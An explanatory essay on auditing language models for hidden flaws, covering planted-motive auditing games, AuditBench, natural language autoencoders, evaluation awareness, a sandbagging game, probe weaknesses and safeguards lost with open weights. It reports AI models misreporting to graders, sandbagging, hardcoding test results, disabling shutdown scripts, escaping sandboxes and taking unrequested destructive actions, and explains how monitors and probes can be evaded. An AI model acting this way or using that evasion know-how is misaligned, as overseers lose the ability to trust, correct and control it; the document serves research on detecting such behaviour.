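In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden property in a model, and other teams try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in March 2025 with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model got its motive. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers, so the language model learns to write answers that score well. Marks and colleagues invented a research paper, supposedly from Oxford University, that listed 52 biases of reward models. The invented paper claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained Haiku on documents about this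 paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases while concealing that it was doing so.

Anyone who asked this model for an omelette recipe might notice that it included chocolate, but the reason was hidden. The model did whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive. They used the training data as well as the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to this data was crucial to their success. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the interpretability tools helped auditors trace the odd behaviour to the documents that had caused it.

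Trenton Bricken and colleagues later repeated the game with AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training data left out the fake documents. The first SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search those documents.

In May 2026, Anthropic tested whether an auditor could manage without this help. It trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on general text without the fake documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the target model, and the researchers varied its other tools. To win, it had to show that the target model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd behaviours.

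According to Anthropic, the agent won 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA and no training data. Without the NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the activations during the answer, which identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The SAE showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea that explained the behaviour. The NLA helped the agent work out why the odd behaviours occurred, but did not help it find significantly more of them.

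Most of the audits still failed. If each audit had a 13% chance of success and the results were independent, then for ten audits:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75*

But the auditor would also have eight or nine reports that missed the motive, and would need a way to recognise the right one. The grader in the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, could do this because it had the correct answer.

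The test was also easier than a real audit because Anthropic trained the NLA on a layer, just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model biases. NLAs it trained on a later layer produced text about individual biases but never about reward models. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had to try several layers.

Searching the right training data was even easier. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fake documents, it did well by searching alone, and using the NLA did not improve its results. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse because they predicted that the cause was in the later stages and searched mainly there.

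### A comparison across 56 models

The hidden motive was a single case, and a tool that works on it may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 different behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

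An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
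| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of the target's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box because they use only text, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. Their success also depended on the helper model. When the agent had to write the tools' inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

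The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the models were trained. For models trained on documents with the milder method of training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations with the same method, the tools made almost no difference. With the stricter method, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

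The advantage of the black-box tools also depended on how the models were trained. Asking a model to continue a text worked best on models trained on documents, probably because the task resembled their training, and revealed the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. When those models were trained with the stricter method, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

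Results for two behaviours show why neither kind of tool is enough. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 runs with chat alone and 8 times with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools that had a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, but having the model write users' messages did, because the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic.

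The agent often had useful internal evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty was harmful because it made them admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. AuditBench came out three months before Anthropic published its NLA results and does not include NLAs.

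### Suspicion that the model does not mention

Developers also look inside models they intend to release and describe some of the results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A common concern in the 2026 cards is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently because of it.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer. In a simulated company, the model learns that the engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the NLA's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

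To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it. By this measure, Claude showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Of 16 evaluations, 10 had a rate above 5%, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test.

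These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. Suppose that the NLA wrongly mentions a test in one description out of 200. The share of transcripts that it would wrongly flag is:

*1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22*

So an error rate of 0.5% could produce a figure close to those for the two coding tests. The result for real conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer there, but they may be more common on prompts that resemble exam questions. The rule can also miss real awareness. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, because the 50 tokens were a small part of a very long response.

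Two experiments support using the measure to compare tests. When the researchers made the prompts in 11 evaluations more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a request from someone in a lab, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every evaluation. When they steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested, the measure rose or fell accordingly.

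Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a black-box tester might also succeed by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But the question may lead the model to a conclusion it hadn't already reached, and a deceptive model could lie.

Later models show the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimated from the model's internals that it privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 reported significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and Anthropic again found that the model did not always state these.

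### Concealment and unauthorised actions

Sometimes outside testing finds a strange behaviour but not the reason for it. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on, from weak clues, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect a mistake in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

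In a more worrying case, a training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone who read the script closely could see the contradiction. The NLA's descriptions also presented the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

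Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and used the edited text to steer the model. It gave odd numbers much more often, which is good evidence that the model had been responding to the reward.

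Internal evidence can also make a model look less deceptive. In another test, Anthropic rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The NLA and an attribution graph both indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only when it reported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone.

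Anthropic has used similar evidence to study actions that go beyond what a user asked for. Mythos Preview, for example, shut down all the evaluation jobs on a system when asked to end one. The blogger akulakov reports that in some episodes of misbehaviour, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active in this model while its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to help, though in ways its users wouldn't have approved of. A feature for concealment might also be active simply because the task involves hiding something.

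The June system card makes a similar claim about Mythos 5, which still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. According to Anthropic, its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell whether the model was aware of this or had misunderstood its limits. Clearer instructions may help a model that has misunderstood its limits, but they are less likely to help one that represents those limits correctly and ignores them.

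### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can easily check it for bad intentions, but the check works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave a bad plan out of the text without giving up the plan. Developers therefore try to keep the written reasoning away from whatever scores the model during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to the scoring in around 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, and this was at least the second such incident at the company. The mistake could help explain why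 the model left so much unsaid, but the link is unproven.

Results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show a related problem. Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often that it suspected a test than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards.

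The lower figure could therefore mean that Mythos 5.2 respects limits better, or that it recognises this kind of test. Anthropic says the suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it assesses the model using interpretability, monitoring and outside testing. As thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was more capable of covert action than earlier models, though it still rated the risk from misalignment as low.

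With white-box access, researchers can separate the two explanations by steering the model away from the idea that it is in a test and seeing whether it behaves worse. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 this way on nine alignment tests during its audit of the model. In the three tests where the unsteered model had shown awareness of being tested, stronger steering reduced both the suspicion the model stated and the suspicion the NLA detected. Without access to the activations, a tester can only try to make the test more realistic.

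### What the successes have in common

In almost every case, the researchers had planted the property or already suspected it. MacDiarmid and colleagues built their probe from a question about danger because they knew the model was dangerous. Anthropic looked for unspoken suspicion because its models had sometimes stated it openly. The NLA did suggest an unexpected reason for the answers in Russian, but only after the researchers had noticed those answers.

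All the successes required access to activations, and several required more. The fake documents were important in the original auditing game, and the training data confirmed the explanation for the answers in Russian. An earlier version of the model can also help. In a 2025 study by Julian Minder and colleagues, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. The study also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout training.

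Anthropic was involved in most of this work, and much of it concerns Claude models whose weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat those experiments. They can repeat AuditBench, which used open models and gave the least favourable results for white-box tools. Anthropic has also published its NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models, so other researchers can test the method.

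## Why does finding nothing not prove that a model is safe?

When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden flaw, or the auditors may have missed one. The result is more reassuring the more often the same audit would find a flaw that was there. Researchers have measured this detection rate mainly for flaws they planted themselves, and weaknesses in their tools could make the rate much lower for other flaws.

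### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 75% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 2,000 models, 100 have a flaw. The audit finds 75 of them and misses 25. It also passes all 1,900 sound models, so:

*chance of a flaw after a clean audit = 25 / (1,900 + 25) ≈ 1.3%*

Now suppose that the people who trained the flawed models knew how the audit worked and hid the flaws well enough that it finds only 10% of them. It now misses 90:

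*chance of a flaw after a clean audit = 90 / (1,900 + 90) ≈ 4.5%*

The auditor gets the same clean report in both cases, although the risk has fallen by almost three quarters in the first and hardly changed in the second. An auditor who thinks the two detection rates are equally likely should use their average, 42.5%, which leaves a risk of 2.9%. For a clean report to reduce the risk to 0.1%, the audit would have to find about 98% of flaws.

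No published audit method comes close to that on difficult cases. When Anthropic's agent used a natural language autoencoder to search for a planted motive, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. If an audit found real flaws at a rate of 13%, a clean result would reduce the risk from 5% to 4.4%. Real flaws may be easier or harder to find than that motive. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a clean audit with an unknown detection rate could easily create it.

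### Explanations leave things out

Researchers have described only part of what any large model represents. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Amodei estimates that they have described a few per cent at most. A search through the known features would miss a flaw that depends on unknown ones.

The usual measures of quality can hide this problem because they are averages. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger occurs once in a million tokens and activates a feature at a strength of 3. An SAE that lacks this feature has an extra squared error of 3² = 9 on that token, but its average error rises by only 0.000009. It can therefore score very well and still lack the feature that responds to the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in the text used to train the SAE, learning the feature would not reduce the training error.

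*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with a lower reconstruction error. But the team couldn't say how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would let them conclude about a model. They also saw no sign that the error would go away.

Attribution graphs are also incomplete because each one explains a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. At the time, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. AI agents can now do some of this work, which makes a larger sample practical. But researchers still can't tell from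 a graph for one prompt what the model will do with a different one.

### An explanation can pass every test and be wrong

Imagine a small network that flags a document for review if it has exactly one of two required signatures. Its inputs *a* and *b* are the strengths with which it detects each signature, normally 1 if the signature is there and 0 if it isn't. It computes:

*h₁ = ReLU(a + b)*
*h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)*
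*output = h₁ − 2h₂*

A researcher might explain the network as flagging either documents with exactly one signature or documents in which the total strength is close to 1.

| Document | a, b | Actual output | Prediction: "exactly one signature" | Prediction: "total close to 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One signature | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both signatures | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
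| One very bold signature | 2, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two faint signatures | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations fit all the ordinary documents. A researcher who tested only those could accept the first explanation, which is more natural but wrong. The network would then unexpectedly let through a document with one bold signature.

In a network this small, anyone can tell which explanation is correct by reading the weights. In a large one, researchers have to test explanations on a sample of inputs, and several incompatible explanations may fit that sample. Changing the activations rules out some of them, but those experiments also cover only the inputs that researchers choose. Nanda and colleagues mention another difficulty, self-repair. If a researcher disables one component, later components may compensate, so the disabled component looks less important than it is.

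The same problem affects transcoders and any other simplified copy of the network. A transcoder's loss doesn't require it to reach the MLP's output by the same steps, or to agree with the MLP on text unlike its training sample. In the example above, a copy trained on ordinary documents could learn the rule "exactly one signature". An attribution graph would then describe the copy correctly but not the original. This seriously limits safety work, because hidden behaviour is most likely to appear on unusual inputs, which are rarest in the copy's training data.

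### Where sparse autoencoders disappointed

Nanda and colleagues expected a probe built from a few SAE features to be more robust than an ordinary probe. Because people could understand the features, they thought the probe would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples and would work better on unfamiliar data. This turned out to be mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model.

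A plausible reason for the first result is that an SAE learns its features from general text, without being trained on the property the researcher wants to detect. If its dictionary misses part of that property, or splits it among many features, a probe that uses only a few features loses some of the information. An ordinary probe can use the whole activation and learns directly from labelled examples.

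When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Much of the improvement came from the model's greater ability to recognise tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had obtained that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not give a better one, although many researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts.

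Researchers can also read too much into a feature that looks meaningful. Even a network with random weights gives each word its own vector. An SAE trained on its activations could therefore find a feature that tracks the word "river" in the input text, although the network has learned nothing about rivers.

Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. For example, researchers used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or place. But if researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it rather than using an SAE. The team made SAEs a lower priority because it thought the results did not justify how much work the field was putting into them. An SAE can therefore give an auditor good leads, but the absence of a worrying feature is weak evidence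 that a model is safe.

### Probes and steering can fail without warning

A probe always produces a score, even for an input that is nothing like its training examples. Suppose that a probe for deception, with the score σ(*w · h + b*), has *b* = −4, and that the model represents some new kind of deception in a direction at right angles to *w*. This adds nothing to the dot product. If nothing else in the activation does either, the score is:

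*σ(0 − 4) ≈ 0.02*

When a deceptive answer is unlike anything in a probe's training data, the probe may report a 2% chance of deception, the same as for an honest answer. The operator cannot tell from that score that the case was new. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but would miss strategic deception.

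Steering can mislead similarly. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not bring out the blackmail that other directions revealed. A researcher who tried only the first group might have concluded that the model behaved well when it took the situation to be real. The 8% figure is also uncertain, because the steering only partly corrected the problem and a better direction might have revealed more.

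Models or inputs that someone has optimised against an internal monitor can also defeat it.

### Larger models and longer tasks

Researchers found many of the best-understood circuits by studying short prompts, but the behaviour that now worries developers often comes from agents that reason at length and use tools. A model that works on a task for an hour may write many thousands of tokens, and the software picks each one partly at random. Methods that trace contributions through one pass of the network can explain a single token, but they can't follow the computation through all those random choices.

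Cost also affects which methods researchers choose. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The model did this when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished solving some maths problems. White-box methods were expensive to use on a model of this size, so the researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they stopped investigating.

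That was a sensible way to explain one known behaviour. It would not have worked for a model that left the relevant reasoning out of its text. Unlike explaining a known behaviour, searching for unknown flaws has no natural stopping point.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router scores the experts for each token and runs only those with the highest scores. Amazon's Ergo uses only 5% of its weights for each token. Researchers who examine a small sample of text may therefore learn little about experts that the router rarely selects.

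The router also makes activation patching harder to interpret. Suppose it scores expert A at 2.1 and expert B at 2.0, and runs only the higher-scoring expert. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.2 will make the model run B instead. The output may then change because the patched information matters, or because different weights are now processing everything else. Researchers can force the model to keep using A, but then they are studying a computation the model would not have carried out by itself.

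### The sandbagging game

All these weaknesses become more serious if someone is trying to fool the auditors. AISI tested this in an auditing game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how AISI set up the game with colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models sandbagged on at least one test, and three were harmless. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models sandbagged. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be harmless.

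The red team trained the sandbagging models to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt, so that it could be sure which models were sandbagging. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test. The harmless models could score at most five points below the models they came from. But the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make harmless models look suspicious.

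To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. It also had to present understandable evidence. The teams first played a trial game with different models, which the red team had made little effort to disguise.

| Round | Blue team's time | Methods allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagger |
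| Final game, phase 1 | 160 person-hours | The same, and probes for deception | 1 of 5 models right |
| Final game, phase 2 | 80 person-hours | The same, and further training of the models | 2 of 5 models right |

In phase 1, the blue team missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three harmless models. By phase 2 it had found the sandbagger it missed, but it still judged only two of the five models correctly. Accusing all five would also have got two right, and accusing none would have got three right.

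The probes gave more useful evidence than the black-box methods. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many of the tests, but the odd habits also triggered them in harmless models. The blue team struggled to decide what score should count as suspicious and had no good way to check the probes' results. The team had contradictory evidence and relied too much on the transcripts.

False alarms like these are costly even if they hardly affect the value of a clean result. Return to the audit that finds 75% of flaws, and suppose that it also wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Of the 2,000 models, it now flags 75 that have a flaw and 190 that don't:

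*share of alarms that are real = 75 / (75 + 190) ≈ 28%*

The risk after a clean audit rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%. But nearly three out of four alarms are false, and a developer who has paid to investigate a few false ones may be slow to act on the next alarm.

Further training gave the best results of the game. When the blue team trained a sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question, the model's full performance came back. This worked for every sandbagger. Training on other tasks did not, and neither did training the models not to refuse. But training on one answer sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

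Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This advice is especially relevant to open models because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same training. A developer who tests a model without doing this training could underestimate what other people will be able to do with it.

The game was harder than a typical audit in some respects because the red team trained the models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its written reasoning. The game was easier in other respects because a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might resist the training that worked here. With only one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial, the results don't give a reliable detection rate. SAEs and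 probes designed for sandbagging looked promising when the researchers tried them afterwards, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging.

### Why two laboratories changed course

Amodei says the programme that Olah began is an attempt to open the black box and understand all its pieces. According to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, success would let people predict what a model will do in new situations, change its goals safely and audit it with high confidence. Only this kind of understanding could make a search that finds no problems close to proof that none exist.

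Google DeepMind's team has stopped making nearly complete reverse engineering its main goal. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by their own and others' progress and thought the goal was still far out of reach. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

His team now starts from a practical problem and measures its progress on a task with a clear result, such as finding a goal planted in a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including black-box ones, and develops new ones only if those fail. The researchers no longer believe that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

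Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had historically concentrated on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It mainly studies how to monitor for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and how to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

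Lindsey's reasons come more from need than from disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers need to learn more from the activations. They also need to explain past incidents, such as AI systems launching cyberattacks on real targets and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

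Incomplete methods are better suited to explaining why a model did something on a particular occasion than to proving that it is safe. An investigator with one event to explain can test a specific hypothesis about it, and a single well-tested finding can show that the model has a problem. To show that a model has no problems, an auditor would have to rule out every possible hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of.

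Partial evidence is also more valuable when combined with other tests. In the first example, the audit missed 25 of the 100 flawed models. Suppose a second test also finds 75% of flaws, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would miss about 6 of those 25, and the risk after two clean results would be roughly 0.3%. But if both tests depend on the same signal, the second may miss all 25, and the risk stays at 1.3%. A white-box test therefore adds most to a black-box test when the two fail for different reasons. A probe that responds to much the same cues as a person reading the transcript would add little, even if it was accurate.

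### The case for complete understanding

Defenders of the ambitious aim object to how the pragmatic approach chooses its problems. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, one reader argues that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. The reader says Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years, and worries that a generation of safety researchers has, without noticing, given up on solving misalignment. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that many small improvements could reduce the risk substantially.

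*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* more specifically criticizes the pragmatic approach for comparing interpretability methods, which require a lot of resources, with black-box methods that don't require the same resources. This comparison favors methods that score well, which may not be the ones that help researchers understand models. The main example is natural language autoencoders. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be false. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the scores.

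Nanda and colleagues partly answer this, because a task can itself test understanding. Researchers who claim to know why a model behaves as it does should be able to predict how a small change to the prompt will affect that behavior. They still consider ambitious work one bet among several, which may succeed with more time and investment, and they would judge it by what people can do with the results. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, this work may need less time and investment than they thought in 2025.

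The pragmatic and ambitious sides differ most over flaws that nobody has anticipated. Tasks with known answers can't measure how well a method finds these flaws, so good scores on those tasks are limited evidence that the pragmatic approach will catch them. The ambitious approach can't yet guarantee that it will catch them either, because nobody has reverse-engineered a frontier model. Researchers on both sides could test their methods by predicting a serious failure from a model's internals before anyone has seen the behaviour, and then producing it.

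## Which safeguards are lost when the weights are released?

A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of every safeguard that depends on the developer running the model. It can no longer choose who uses the model, see their requests or withdraw it. Anyone who runs a copy can decide whether to use filters and monitors. Refusal training is part of the weights, so each copy includes it, but people can alter it by changing the weights.

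A safeguard can be built into the weights, added in the software around the model, or enforced through the developer's control of access. AISI groups safeguards for open models in a similar way and says that users can trivially disable those in the surrounding software.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who can switch it off after release | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of users | Control of access | Anyone, by downloading the weights | Vetting before the full release, and by companies that host a copy |
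| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Surrounding software | Whoever runs the copy | Optional filters for operators who want them |
| Monitors that read activations | Surrounding software | Whoever runs the copy | Operators can train and run their own |
| Steering at run time | Surrounding software | Whoever runs the copy | Operators can apply their own |
| Refusal training | Weights | Anyone who alters the weights | Refusal in unaltered copies |
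| Usage logs | Surrounding software | Whoever runs the copy | Download counts and public traces of use |
| Later corrections | Control of access | Anyone who keeps the old version | A new version for people who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | Control of access | Anyone who already has a copy | A slower spread of new copies |

A developer that also hosts the model, as Amazon does with Ergo, can keep all eight safeguards on its own service. But a person the service refuses can download the weights instead.

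### Vetting and logs

Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them with little human help. Anthropic therefore gave access only to vetted partners, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card. A developer could ask people to identify themselves before downloading open weights, but anyone who downloaded them could share them with people who had not identified themselves.

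Logs let a developer connect requests that look harmless on their own. Someone who asks about weaknesses in one company's network may be its administrator, but someone who asks about forty companies in a night is much less likely to be an administrator checking their own network. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that over six months its staff identified and disrupted a series of cyber operations that used Claude, some by suspected state-sponsored groups.

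The company can also restrict one account without changing the model for everyone else. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Tests before launch suggested the tool could help people send spam, so Anthropic added an option to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that none of this is possible when a model runs on the user's own computer, so nobody has a full picture of how people use open models.

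### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system judges each part of an answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless without it. A first stage that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage.

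In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 5 in 10,000 exchanges. An earlier version had refused 38 in 10,000. People then spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system, and none found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

These safeguards are all separate from the model that answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's public models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, while some outside testers get models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anyone who runs an open model can choose to run it with reduced safeguards without asking the developer.

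Developers sometimes publish filters alongside open weights. AISI considers them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that want to build safeguards into their own products. A school that sets up a homework assistant, for example, has good reason to leave the filter on.

### Monitors protect only while someone runs them

Part of Anthropic's system reads activations instead of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar monitors that Google DeepMind uses in its public Gemini service. The paper's probe checks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, which takes less than one ten-thousandth of the computation needed for another language model to read the request.

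The difficult part is combining the scores of separate tokens into one score for the whole prompt. Suppose that positive scores indicate an attack, and that a harmful request consists of 20 tokens that score 5 each. Every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is:

*(20 × 5 − 20 × 1) / 40 = 2*

If the user puts the same request in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is:

*(20 × 5 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.88*

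A probe that uses the average catches the short prompt and misses the long one. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that, in simplified form, uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which is 5 in both prompts. A single stray token with a score of 5 wouldn't cause a false alarm, because it would raise the average of its group only to −0.4.

The researchers also passed the cases in which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the difference was uncertain. But their improvements did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapted to the monitor.

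Even an accurate probe only produces a score. Other software has to compare that score with a threshold and stop the answer if needed. Without that software, the weights produce the same answer as they would without the probe.

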